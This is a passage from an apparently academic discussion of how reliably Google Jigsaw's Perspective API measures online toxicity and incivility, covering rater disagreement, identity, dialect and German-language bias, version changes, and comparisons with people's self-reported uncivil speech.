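In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) had 17,280 Americans rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the anonymous forum 4chan. Five people rated each comment on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". All five gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments.

The remaining 85% overstates how much people disagree about ordinary conversation. Kumar and colleagues used Perspective to choose the comments, and took half of them from scores between 0.5 and 0.8, where people in a pilot study had tended to disagree. They also counted any difference in ratings as disagreement, even one between "not at all toxic" and "slightly toxic". Comments with a median rating of "not at all toxic" made up 53% of the collection. Raters were unanimous about 28% of those, or 15%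 of all comments, so nearly every unanimous verdict was that a comment was harmless.

Raters agreed even less about what made a comment toxic. When all five considered a comment toxic, they chose the same set of categories, such as insult or threat, only 0.4% of the time. Researchers should therefore be cautious about using Perspective's attribute scores to conclude that one forum has more insults and another more identity attacks.

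Disagreement can also come from mistakes. Pachinger and colleagues, who had Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments rated again, examined 60 posts that three raters called toxic and two did not. They found something open to interpretation in 46 of them. Seven were clearly insults or incitement and four were clearly harmless, so some raters had plainly made mistakes on those 11. In 12 posts the target was not a person. In one of these, an editor called another's edits "ridiculous", and readers could reasonably disagree about whether that insults the editor who made them. Coders face the same question when they distinguish name-calling from aspersion.

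Better training could presumably have prevented most of the 11 errors, but not most of the other disagreements. The raters were data science students, mostly from Eastern Europe, so the proportions might differ for Jigsaw's crowd workers.

### How identity and belief affect ratings

Kumar and colleagues estimated how each characteristic of a rater changed the odds of calling a comment at least moderately toxic, holding the others constant. The odds are the chance that a rater calls a comment toxic divided by the chance that they don't. The last column below converts the odds ratios into percentages, assuming that the comparison group calls 30% of comments toxic.

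| Rater | Comparison group | Odds ratio | Comments called toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion is very important to them | Religion is not important | 1.84 | 44% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 39% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 36% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 | 33% |
| Conservative | Liberal | 1.02 (not significant) | 31% |
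| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.78 | 25% |

Religious and LGBTQ+ raters both called more comments toxic, though they may well have objected to different ones.

Kumar and colleagues also gave each participant a personal threshold for Perspective's score, to predict which comments that person would not want to see. Average accuracy rose from 37% with one threshold for everybody to 68%. Much of this gain reflects how poorly the common threshold performed. They had chosen it to maximise F1, which meant flagging most comments, and their figures imply that flagging none would have been right about 60% of the time. They also don't mention testing the personal thresholds on separate comments, and each person had rated only 20. Setting a threshold for each demographic group helped much less, raising accuracy by 21% at best, so people within a group still differed a great deal.

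Raters' beliefs can matter more than their group membership. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts. Five were hostile to Black people but contained no swearing, five contained harmless swearing, and five were in African-American English, a set of varieties of English common among Black Americans. People who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts much less offensive (r = −0.51), and conservatives found them less offensive than liberals did (r = −0.37). But conservatives found the harmless swearing slightly more offensive than liberals did (r = 0.17). These opposite tendencies may explain why Kumar and colleagues found almost no difference between conservatives and liberals across a broad mix of comments.

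In a second study, Sap and colleagues compared Perspective's scores for 571 posts with ratings from 173 people. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them. This is weak evidence that Perspective's scores reflect a racist point of view, because both correlations are low, the difference between them narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), and Sap and colleagues describe the analysis as a pilot.

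### Raters from the groups discussed

Jigsaw could recruit raters from the groups that comments are about. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues at Google and Jigsaw tested this with three pools of American raters: one African American, one LGBTQ, and a control pool that was neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 news comments, two-thirds of which the team had selected because they mentioned one of the two groups.

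The pools rated comments similarly overall. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ pool and did not differ significantly from those of the African-American pool. The largest gap was for threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.71 times those of the African-American pool.

The pools differed more on individual comments. For about 12% of comments, a specialist pool's mean rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on the four-point scale, and the differences went in both directions. Some of these gaps are due to chance. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.9 points, two panels of five from the same population will differ by a point or more about 8% of the time. But chance doesn't explain why 71% of the comments with large gaps mentioned one of the groups, compared with about 49% of those with no gap.

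The table gives four of the comments that divided raters most.

| Comment | Perspective | Control raters who called it toxic | Raters from the group discussed who called it toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| "he's not brown enough for ya to be labeled a terrorist" | 0.56 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Points out that a killer was Black and the victims white, which the news story had left out | 0.38 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
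| "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" | 0.50 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Calls homosexuality a deviation from normal behaviour | 0.74 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Raters who belonged to the group a comment discussed were sometimes more lenient than control raters and sometimes stricter. They accepted a sarcastic remark about a double standard and an expression of fear for gay relatives, both of which most control raters marked as toxic, but they objected to an insinuation about Black crime that the control raters accepted.

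Goyal and colleagues say that Perspective's scores are mostly closer to the control pool's ratings than to the specialist pool's. Of the 12 comments they list, eight have scores closer to the control pool's ratings, three have scores closer to the specialist pool's, and one has a score halfway between. This is suggestive, but they chose comments that showed extreme disagreement.

The choice of raters also affected how well the models the team trained on each pool's labels performed. On HateCheck, a set of tests for hate speech detection, the model trained on LGBTQ raters' labels had an AUC of 0.792, compared with 0.746 for the control model and 0.664 for Perspective. On Civil Comments, whose labels come from ordinary crowd workers, the LGBTQ model did worst (0.869) and Perspective did best (0.974). A classifier will tend to appear most accurate when the test labels come from people like its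 raters.

Researchers know little about Perspective's raters. When Fortune (2019) asked Jigsaw about racial bias, a Jigsaw representative acknowledged that Perspective was susceptible to bias but did not say where the raters came from.

### Party and conversation

People's ratings also depend on the speaker's party. In Vargiu and colleagues' experiment, participants rated the other party's attacks 6.6 points higher on a 100-point scale than their own party's. An audience made up 80% of the speaker's supporters would therefore rate the same attack about 4 points lower than an audience made up 80% of opponents. This difference is modest, about a sixth of the ratings' standard deviation.

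Perspective gives an attack the same score whichever party the reader supports. This helps researchers compare what politicians of two parties wrote, but makes the scores less useful for measuring how much incivility the politicians' followers perceived.

Seeing the conversation around a comment can also change how raters judge it. In Xenos, Pavlopoulos and Androutsopoulos (2021), *Context Sensitivity Estimation in Toxicity Detection*, five new people rated each of 10,000 Civil Comments after reading the comment it replied to. Compared with the original ratings, the share of raters who found the comment toxic fell for 24% of comments, rose for 10% and stayed the same for the rest. One reply accused someone of "innate bigotry and racism". Without context, 70% of raters called it toxic, but none of the new raters did after reading the earlier comment, which accused Chinese immigrants of destroying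 their own country's environment.

Some of these changes must be due to the new raters, since nobody rated the same comment both ways. Most of the changes were also small. When Xenos and colleagues reduced the ratings to toxic or non-toxic, the label stayed the same for about 95% of comments.

Madhyastha, Founta and Specia (2023), in *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, found the opposite effect. They collected 1,500 comments that Reddit's moderators had removed. Raters who saw only the comment called it toxic 33.5% of the time, compared with 37.9% for raters who also saw the original post's title and image.

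However, the second group judged the comment and the post together, and in 15.7% of their toxic verdicts they found only the title or image toxic. Without those verdicts, the rate would be about 32%, slightly below the rate for comments alone. The two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to, and neither is good evidence that context generally makes a comment itself seem more toxic.

If context makes replies seem milder more often than harsher, scores based on the text alone will tend to be too high for replies. Original posts need less context, so part of the gap that Singh and colleagues found between replies and original posts on X could come from this error.

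Madhyastha and colleagues also grouped raters by political orientation. Among raters who saw only the comment, right-leaning raters judged 10.2% of comments toxic by majority vote, compared with about a quarter for left-leaning and centrist raters. This gap is far larger than any political difference in Kumar and colleagues' much bigger sample. When right-leaning raters also saw the post, their figure was only 4.8%. Each person could rate up to 50 comments, so as few as 30 people could have supplied the right-leaning group's ratings in each condition. The raters did not know which party the commenters supported, so the result does not show that people excuse their own side.

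### What an average score means when readers divide

Suppose that a share w of raters belongs to some group, that a share a of the group finds a comment toxic, and that a share b of everyone else does. The expected label for the comment is

wa + (1 − w)b.

Goyal and colleagues put the LGBTQ share of the US population at 4.5%. If every LGBTQ rater found a comment toxic and nobody else did, the expected label would be 0.045, the same as for a mild swear word that 4.5% of every group finds toxic. A random panel of ten has a 63% chance of including no LGBTQ rater, in which case the label would be 0.

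Perspective can return the same score of 0.5 for very different patterns of opinion. Half of every group might object to a comment, or one half of the population might object strongly while the other half sees nothing wrong. Raters might also be unsure and give a different answer the next day.

If the scores are accurate probabilities, their average is the chance that a randomly chosen rater would object to a randomly chosen post. That is a reasonable measure of incivility for a general audience resembling the raters. It provides little information about a feed whose readers mostly belong to one group, and it can't distinguish a forum that a few people find unbearable from one that many find slightly rude.

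### Random error and systematic error

Random error, meaning error unrelated to what the researcher is comparing, usually makes a real relationship look weaker. At roughly the reliability in the earlier example with five posts per person, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as about 0.20. Adding more people would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it back to 0.40.

Classifier errors that differ systematically between the groups or periods being compared can create a finding where there is none. Suppose 2% of posts in each of two groups are uncivil, and a classifier finds 60% of those. If it also wrongly flags 3% of civil posts in group A and 5% in group B, it will flag about 4.1% of all posts in group A and 6.1% in group B, even though incivility is equally common in both.

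| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly uncivil posts | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Correct flags, as a share of all posts | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| False flags, as a share of all posts | 2.9% | 4.9% |
| Reported incivility | 4.1% | 6.1% |

Group B appears almost 50% more uncivil. With a million posts from each group, the difference would be highly statistically significant even though it isn't real. If the false positive rate were 3% in both groups, the errors would not create a difference.

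Random error can also bias results. A researcher who wants to know whether a forum's rules affect how long people stay might control for the forum's toxicity. If the toxicity score is noisy, controlling for it removes only part of the effect of toxicity, and the researcher may attribute the rest to the rules.

Researchers can look for systematic error by having people rate a sample of texts from each group, subtracting the classifier's score from each rating, and comparing the average differences between groups. Code from the Community Data Science Collective similarly correlates these errors with mentions of gender, religion, race and other characteristics. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 1, about 250 rated texts from each group give an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 0.05.

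### Naming a group

Perspective's best-known systematic error is scoring comments as more toxic when they mention certain identities. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 13* records early tests in which "I am a man" scored 20% and "I am a gay black woman" scored 87%. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, raters had labelled as toxic most of the training comments containing terms for race, religion and gender, so the model learned to treat the terms themselves as signs of toxicity.

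In 2018 Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw proposed correcting the bias by adding harmless texts containing identity terms to the training data. To test for remaining bias, Borkan and colleagues later calculated the AUC for telling toxic comments that did not mention a group from harmless comments that did. If the AUC is 0.80, a harmless comment that names the group will outscore a toxic comment that does not about 20% of the time.

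The remedy appears to have helped, but not enough to make comparisons reliable. By 2022 Perspective had an AUC of 0.994 on a synthetic test set that Goyal and colleagues used to measure bias. But in 2021 Hede and colleagues still got scores of 0.5 or more from harmless sentences containing words such as "gay" and "Muslim".

Even a small remaining effect could distort a comparison between forums. Suppose that naming a group adds 0.10 to a post's score. If 40% of posts in an LGBTQ forum name a group and 5% of those in a gardening forum do, the LGBTQ forum's average will be 0.035 higher for that reason alone. That difference is larger than the ten-year rise in the scores of tweets from Congress, which was 0.027.

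### Dialect, swearing and reclaimed slurs

Errors can also depend on how people speak. Goyal and colleagues cite earlier research in which Perspective tended to score comments in African-American English as more toxic than other comments. They also cite a finding that harmless tweets by drag queens were more likely to score as toxic than tweets by known white supremacists.

Raters' reactions to dialect offer a partial explanation. In Sap and colleagues' larger set of posts, conservatives rated posts in African-American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. The gap in racism ratings was more than twice as large for posts containing a reclaimed slur, an insulting word that members of the targeted group use among themselves. Some raters may have judged these posts by the word alone.

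White and Black raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found posts in African-American English. Hiring more Black raters might therefore do less to correct the bias than telling all raters about the dialect.

Perspective makes a related error with friendly swearing. Kumar and colleagues looked at the 100 comments whose Perspective scores were furthest above people's ratings, and most contained profanity that people did not consider toxic. One was "holy shit, you are perfect!", which scored 0.83 although all five raters called it "not at all toxic". Of the 100 comments whose scores were furthest below people's ratings, 39 attacked minorities, women or LGBTQ people.

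These errors would distort a comparison of incivility between Black and white users, or between a group of friends who swear and a forum whose members demean minorities without swearing. Controlling for topic would not remove the errors, because people can discuss the same topic in different dialects.

### Abuse directed at politicians

Many political scientists compare the messages that different politicians receive. The Center for American Women and Politics (CAWP) at Rutgers University describes research that used Perspective to measure the toxicity of replies to candidates' tweets and related it to the candidates' gender and race. Such research depends on the scores being equally accurate for every group of candidates.

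*An Evaluation of the Google Perspective API by Race and Gender* (Nakka, 2025) tested that assumption on one million tweets directed at state legislators in all 50 states in January 2021. Perspective was better at predicting toxicity towards men than towards women. It also did better for some racial groups than for others, though the pattern was less simple.

Lower accuracy could make abuse of women look either rarer or more common than it is. Perspective may miss condescending messages because they contain few openly hostile words. It may also score harmless messages that mention women too high, because the word "women" raised scores in Hede and colleagues' tests.

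A small difference in recall could hide a real gap. Suppose that 5% of messages to men and 6% of messages to women are abusive, and that a classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless messages to each group. If it finds 60% of the abuse aimed at men but 50% of the abuse aimed at women, it will flag about 3.9% of the messages to each group. A researcher would conclude that men and women receive abuse at the same rate, although the rate for women is a fifth higher. Nakka's finding gives reason to check for such errors before accepting a gap or the absence of one.

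### German and other languages

Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Bias*, found that Perspective gave German texts much higher toxicity scores than texts in other languages. They began with 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries. The median score was 0.075 in Germany, Austria and Switzerland and 0.023 in the other countries.

Nogara and colleagues tested whether German tweets score higher because of the language or because people who write in German are ruder. They translated 10,000 German tweets about Covid-19 vaccines into English by computer and scored both versions. The German version typically scored 0.085 higher. Italian tweets scored about the same as their English translations, so translation into English did not generally lower scores. When they translated Italian tweets into German and English, the German versions again scored higher. This is strong evidence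 that the language itself raised the scores, because any insults in those tweets came from Italian users.

German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher for toxicity than English summaries of the same topics, though few people would call either uncivil.

The cause is unknown. A handful of exact values accounted for more than 10% of all scores for tweets from the German-speaking countries, which suggests a technical fault. Neither letters such as "ä" and "ü" nor particular words explained the pattern. Nogara and colleagues attribute it to Perspective's multilingual model. But German stayed on an older model when Jigsaw launched the multilingual one in December 2021, and it is unclear which model produced their scores.

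The increase in flagged tweets depends on the threshold. At 0.7, the German versions produced ten times as many flagged tweets as their English translations, and the median increase across all thresholds was 430%. Nogara and colleagues report that the difference between the German and English scores correlates at 0.9 with the German score, and conclude that the bias is greater for more toxic tweets. That correlation is partly automatic, because the German score is used to calculate the difference. A tweet with an unusually high German score will tend to have a lower English one even if the bias is the same for all tweets.

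This bias casts doubt on studies that compare countries. Nogara and colleagues point to one that found German messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory more toxic than English ones on Telegram, and to another in which a German website was among the most toxic domains on the far-right platform Dissenter. Those findings could still be true, but Perspective's scores are poor evidence for them. Comparisons between German speakers are safer, since a constant bias would cancel out, though the unusual clusters of scores could affect how many messages count as toxic if the threshold falls near a cluster.

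Subtracting each language's average score removes the bias, but it also removes any real difference between countries. Translating everything into English before scoring avoids that, but it adds translation errors and may lose slang or swear words.

### Silent retraining

Perspective can also give the same text different scores on different dates. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon and colleagues tested whether such changes affected published conclusions. They rescored texts from HELM, a public comparison of language models that adds new models over time. HELM had used Perspective to measure how toxic each model's writing was.

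Rescoring the same texts in April 2023 changed the ranking of the models, both by the share of texts that counted as toxic and by the average of the highest scores. Since the texts were unchanged, the new order reflected changes in Perspective. A model could have appeared less toxic than an older one only because its texts were scored by a later version of Perspective.

Studies of people's posts face the same risk. Someone who scored comments month by month during 2022 would have seen measured toxicity fall suddenly in May, when Wu and Resnick saw Perspective's scores drop. If a platform had introduced a new moderation policy that month, the researcher might have credited the policy. A control group scored at the same time would help if the new version changed scores equally for both groups.

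Researchers can largely avoid the problem by scoring all the texts within a few days, or by using a classifier whose version they can keep the same. Neither helps someone who wants to compare new results with published scores from an unknown version of Perspective. That person can rescore the old texts until 31 December 2026, if those texts still exist, but after that date any differences between versions will be permanent.

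## Testing the scores against people's reports of their own uncivil speech

Researchers can also test toxicity scores by asking people how uncivil they are online and comparing their answers with the scores of their posts. Unlike coders, who see only the words, the people who wrote the posts know whether they were joking and whom they meant to hurt. But people forget or flatter themselves, and classifiers miss sarcasm. Because these errors are mostly different, strong agreement between self-reports and scores would be good evidence for both. Weak agreement is harder to interpret because it doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

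Hopp and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with people's reports of their own uncivil speech and called the comparison a proof of concept. Jigsaw employed two of the four researchers and had an interest in the result, but the team published enough detail for readers to reanalyse it.

### Linking survey answers to posts

The survey company Qualtrics recruited adult US citizens who used both Facebook and Twitter and had posted at least 50 items on each. Participants authorised an application to collect their posts before they answered the survey. Only 13.5% of the people who began the process provided valid data. Taking part meant letting researchers collect years of posts, so people who had posted a lot of abuse may have dropped out. Those who stayed knew researchers could check their answers, which may have made them more honest than people in an ordinary survey.

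The filter for political posts left 442 people on Facebook and 270 on Twitter. Because 204 people had political posts on both platforms, the Twitter result comes largely from the same people and survey answers as the Facebook result, so it is not an independent replication.

Hopp and colleagues knew of no existing survey questions about people's own uncivil speech, so they wrote four. Each asked how often people did something when communicating with others online, from 1 (never) to 7 (very frequently).

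| How often do you... | Average answer, Facebook sample | Attribute compared |
|---|---|---|
| use vulgar language? | 2.67 | Obscene language |
| describe others in terms you would not want used about you? | 2.50 | Insult |
| verbally threaten others? | 1.30 | Threat |
| use negative stereotypes to describe others? | 1.88 | Identity-based hate |

Some of these pairs match only loosely. A Democrat who calls opponents "Republicans" could truthfully answer "very frequently" to the second question without insulting anyone. The last question is about stereotypes, which people can express calmly, while the attribute paired with it covers anger, disgust or hatred towards a group.

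The study did not test the severe toxicity or sexually explicit attributes. It also left out the general toxicity score, the one most researchers use.

### A weak positive correlation

For their main result, Hopp and colleagues averaged each person's four survey answers into one composite and the four attribute scores into another. They compared the composites using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of people ranked in the same order on both measures minus the share ranked in opposite orders. Tau was 0.12 on Facebook and 0.13 on Twitter. Ignoring ties, this means that the same person ranked as more uncivil on both measures in about 56% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

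To make the result easier to compare with other studies, they converted tau into the more familiar correlation r with the formula

r = sin(π × tau ÷ 2).

This gives r = 0.19 on Facebook (99% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.32) and r = 0.21 on Twitter (0.04 to 0.36). The conversion is approximate because the formula assumes normally distributed scores, and these were not. Both intervals exclude zero, so some relationship probably exists. But the survey answers and the scores share only about 4% of their variation, far too little to identify uncivil individuals.

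Hopp and colleagues argue that people's ability to report their own incivility accurately supports Papacharissi's view that incivility is a deliberate tactic, not a spontaneous outburst. Such a small correlation is weak support for this view, and people can also accurately report a bad habit they didn't choose, such as losing their temper every week.

### Posting often and posting uncivilly

The correlation may not reflect tone, because the composite scores include the weight for posting frequency. If people who post about politics a lot also describe themselves as more uncivil, the composite scores would correlate with self-reports even if Perspective's scores were random numbers. A correlation for unweighted averages would have ruled this out, but Hopp and colleagues do not report one.

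Kim and colleagues provide some evidence that people who post more often about politics also write more toxic comments. In autumn 2018 they asked 2,200 Americans how often they wrote Facebook posts about politics or controversial social issues. They also showed each person three Facebook news posts and asked how they would reply, even if they would not normally comment. Perspective then scored the 6,567 usable comments for toxicity.

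| Self-reported political posting on Facebook | Average toxicity of comments written in the survey |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.18 |
| A few times a week or less | 0.19 |
| About once a day or more | 0.22 |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is statistically significant but small, about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation. Scores differed more by how willing people were to comment on a particular article, averaging 0.26 when they said they would definitely have commented in real life and 0.17 when they said they definitely would not have.

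Kim and colleagues did not ask anyone how uncivil they were, so their study does not test self-reports of incivility. It also shows the risk of using comments written for a survey in place of real ones. Survey comments by self-described frequent commenters scored 0.22 on average, while real Facebook comments on the same set of articles scored 0.33. Part of this gap arises because some articles attract both more comments and harsher ones, and comparing comments on the same article reduces it from 0.11 to 0.07. The researchers suggest that people may have restrained themselves in the survey. Another likely reason is that each respondent wrote at most three comments, whereas a few very active and hostile Facebook users can write hundreds.

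### Agreement no better than chance

Hopp and colleagues also classified people as civil or uncivil, once by their survey answers and once by their scores. A person counted as uncivil on a measure if they were more than one standard deviation above its average. The two classifications agreed for 78.5% of people on Facebook and 76.7% on Twitter.

These percentages look high only because both methods classed most people as civil. The table compares them with the agreement expected by chance, calculated from the published counts. The last two columns show the share of people the scores classed as uncivil, first among those whose own answers classed them as uncivil and then among everyone else.

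| | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa | Self-described uncivil people flagged | Others flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: profanity | 72.6% | 73.5% | −0.03 | 8 of 85 (9%) | 44 of 357 (12%) |
| Facebook: name-calling | 78.5% | 78.0% | 0.02 | 8 of 61 (13%) | 42 of 381 (11%) |
| Facebook: threats | 83.0% | 82.9% | 0.01 | 4 of 33 (12%) | 46 of 409 (11%) |
| Facebook: stereotypes | 79.6% | 77.9% | 0.08 | 11 of 52 (21%) | 49 of 390 (13%) |
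| Twitter: profanity | 75.6% | 73.0% | 0.09 | 10 of 51 (20%) | 25 of 219 (11%) |
| Twitter: name-calling | 76.3% | 74.7% | 0.06 | 8 of 42 (19%) | 30 of 228 (13%) |
| Twitter: threats | 78.1% | 78.0% | 0.01 | 4 of 24 (17%) | 39 of 246 (16%) |
| Twitter: stereotypes | 76.7% | 76.6% | 0.00 | 5 of 34 (15%) | 34 of 236 (14%) |

Every kappa is below 0.1. For profanity on Facebook, agreement was slightly worse than chance, but the difference is two people (8 flagged, when chance would give 10), which is too small to be meaningful on its own. Labeling all 442 people civil would have matched their own answers 80.8% of the time, more often than the scores did.

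Splitting people into two groups discards most of the information, and the same two profanity measures were positively correlated (tau = 0.11). The scores may have distinguished people who never swear from those who sometimes do, without identifying the people who swear most.

The weight for posting frequency made that failure more likely. On Facebook, the cut-off for profanity was a weighted score of about 0.39. Anyone who made fewer than about one political post every two years could not reach it, even if every post was full of obscenities. Someone whose posts had average profanity would pass it by making about seven political posts a year. People were therefore classed as profane partly because they posted more about politics.

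### Whether each score matches its own question

If the attributes measure different forms of incivility, the profanity score should correlate more strongly with answers about vulgar language than with answers about threats. Psychologists call this kind of comparison a multitrait–multimethod analysis. The table shows the taus for Facebook, with the matching pairs in bold.

| Survey question | Profanity score | Insult score | Threat score | Identity-hate score |
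|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulgar language | **0.11** | −0.03 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Name-calling | 0.07 | **0.06** | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Threats | 0.00 | −0.03 | **0.08** | 0.03 |
| Stereotypes | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | **0.21** |

The correlations average about 0.12 for the matching pairs and 0.06 for the others. The strongest match is for stereotypes, but the stereotypes question correlates at least as strongly with the threat score. On Twitter, the averages are nearly the same, at 0.10 for the matching pairs and 0.09 for the others. A researcher could not use these scores to claim that one person makes threats while another uses slurs.

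On Twitter, the insult, identity-hate and threat scores ranked people in nearly the same order, so they are of little use for distinguishing these forms of incivility. The insult and identity-hate scores correlated at r = 0.99, and both correlated with the threat score at about 0.95. Some of this correlation arises because all three scores were weighted by posting frequency.

The average scores also ranked the forms of incivility differently from people's own reports. People reported vulgar language most often and threats least often, but on Twitter the profanity score had the lowest average of the four (0.11), below the threat score (0.13), and the identity-hate score had the highest (0.19). This may be because people swear less when they write about politics. Alternatively, equal scores on different attributes may not represent equal amounts of incivility, in which case averaging the four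 gives some forms more influence than others for no good reason.

### Correcting for unreliability

Researchers often estimate what a correlation would be without random error by dividing it by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together:

corrected r = observed r ÷ √(reliability of the survey × reliability of the scores).

Hopp and colleagues report Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the items in a scale vary together and is a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha. It was 0.77 for the survey composite, 0.69 for the Facebook scores and 0.86 for the Twitter scores.

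| | Observed r | Calculation | Corrected r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.19 | 0.19 ÷ √(0.77 × 0.69) | 0.26 |
| Twitter | 0.21 | 0.21 ÷ √(0.77 × 0.86) | 0.26 |

Inconsistency among the items therefore does little to explain why the relationship is weak. Applying the same correction to the ends of the 99% intervals gives a range of about 0.05 to 0.44 on both platforms.

Alpha does not capture every kind of random error, however. It shows whether the four attributes agree about the posts the researchers happened to collect, but not whether another set of posts by the same person would give a similar result. If someone's only political post is an angry, obscene threat against an ethnic group, the post will score high on all four attributes, which raises alpha even if the person's next ten posts would have been mild. The shared weight also raises alpha. The corrected figure of 0.26 is therefore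 probably too low as an estimate of the correlation without random error.

The size of the underestimate depends on how many posts each person contributed. The average was about 22 political posts on Facebook, but the standard deviation was 92, so a few people must have posted hundreds of times and most far less than the average. A person with the average weight made about 1.1 political posts a year, or about eight over the seven and a half years of a typical account. The formula from the earlier section on people with few posts, with the same invented value of k = 16, gives eight posts a reliability of 8 ÷ (8 + 16), or 0.33. Using 0.33 in place of alpha raises the corrected correlation on Facebook to 0.38. This is only an illustration, but it shows how much the result depends on a type of error that alpha ignores.

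Correcting for random error cannot show that the scores measure incivility. If the composites correlate because both reflect how much people post, the correction will strengthen the correlation, but it will still be due to how much people post.

### Forgetting, shame and mismatched questions

Hopp and colleagues noticed that when the two classifications disagreed about profanity and name-calling, people were more often uncivil by their own answers than by their scores. For threats and stereotypes, the reverse was more common. They suggest that people have a poor memory of routine behaviour such as swearing and are reluctant to admit to threats and bigotry.

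Both suggestions are plausible, but the pattern is poor evidence for them because it depends on the cut-offs. The cut-off, one standard deviation above the average, was about 4.5 on the seven-point scale for vulgar language but only 2.3 for threats. Someone who answered 3 to both questions would count as uncivil for threats but civil for vulgar language. The number of people above each cut-off also depends on the shape of the distribution, so a surplus on one side doesn't show that people exaggerated or concealed anything. Hopp and colleagues describe the division as rough.

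Forgetting also does not explain why people report more profanity than the scores show, because people who swear so routinely that they no longer notice should report less.

False answers lower a correlation only if people misstate their incivility by different amounts. The correlation would fall if the most abusive people understated theirs the most, but it wouldn't change if everyone understated theirs by one point. The threat question was especially vulnerable to this problem. Its average answer was 1.30, so most people must have chosen "never", and their answers could barely be used to rank them.

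The mismatch between the questions and the posts is probably a bigger problem. People were answering about everything they wrote on the internet, while the scores covered only their political posts on one platform, about 1% of the messages collected. Someone might swear constantly about football, in group chats or on another website, but never in those political posts. The questions were also about present habits, while the posts went back years.

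This mismatch explains the poor result on profanity better than classifier error does, because swear words are among the easiest things for a classifier to detect. The scores flagged only 8 of the 85 people who said they often used vulgar language. The most likely reasons are that most of the swearing happened elsewhere and that the weight kept infrequent posters below the cut-off.

### How accurate the scores were for single posts

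To check for classifier error, Hopp and colleagues had two people label 600 random political posts, 300 from each platform, as civil or uncivil. The coders agreed on 98.5% of the posts and settled the rest by discussion. Perspective's classifications matched their final labels on 95.5% of the posts. Of the 27 mismatches, 18 were classified as uncivil only by Perspective and 9 only by the coders.

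The 95.5% figure includes several hundred posts that were obviously civil. Precision and recall would be more informative, but calculating them requires the number of posts that both Perspective and the coders labeled uncivil, which the team does not report. That number can be estimated from Gwet's AC1, which the team reports instead of kappa. AC1 was 0.95 overall, 0.93 on Facebook and 0.96 on Twitter. Allowing for rounding, those values imply that Perspective and the coders agreed on between about 16 and 47 uncivil posts.

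| Posts that both called uncivil | Precision | Recall | Kappa | Agreement from calling every post civil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 47% | 64% | 0.52 | 95.8% |
| 47 | 72% | 84% | 0.75 | 90.7% |

In the less favourable case, a program that called every post civil would have agreed with the coders slightly more often than Perspective did. But the precision and recall in both rows are decent for such rare material, and much better than the near-zero agreement between the scores and people's descriptions of themselves. Because the coders judged only whether a post was uncivil, the check does not show whether each attribute detected the right form of incivility.

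Kim and colleagues also found that Perspective ranked single comments well. They showed online workers pairs of comments and asked which was more uncivil, telling them to consider whether any profanity expressed disrespect or just excitement. Each of 2,000 comments, half from Facebook and half from the survey, appeared in 20 comparisons. How often workers chose a comment as more uncivil correlated with its toxicity score at 0.79. The sample contained equal numbers of comments from ten levels of toxicity, so the correlation would be lower for ordinary comments, most of which score low. Whether a comment contained any of 295 listed swear words and insults correlated with its toxicity score at 0.65, nearly as strongly as the workers' choices did.

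### A later study with donated Reddit comments

Cerulli, Tessa and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity*, with more text per person and more of Perspective's attributes. They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to link their Reddit accounts. Of the 331 people who did so, 171 met the minimum of 50 comments and a combined 1,500 words and punctuation marks. The team rejected 56 of them for rushing or failing attention checks, and one never submitted the questionnaire. The remaining 114 had written 56,892 comments, an average of 499 each.

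One question asked how often each month people resorted to "using uncivil comments/content on social media", from "very rarely" to "very frequently". Another asked how often they were the target of such content. The table gives the rank correlations with Perspective's scores that were still significant at the team's lenient threshold of p < 0.1 after correction for the number of tests.

| Summary of a person's comment scores | Says they are uncivil | Says they are a target |
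|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, median | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Toxicity, 75th percentile | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Severe toxicity, median | not significant | 0.31 |
| Identity attack, 75th percentile | 0.32 | 0.33 |

No correlation involving insults or sexually explicit language remained significant after the correction. This means little for insults, because the team had grouped measures that correlated at 0.8 or more and kept only one from each group, so another measure may have replaced the insult score.

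The correlation of 0.34 between self-reported incivility and median toxicity is higher than the 0.19 and 0.21 that Hopp and colleagues found, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.17 to 0.50, so chance could explain the difference. The 0.34 is also probably an overestimate. With 114 people and so many tests, only correlations of about 0.3 or more could reach significance, and estimates that exceed such a high threshold tend to be inflated by chance.

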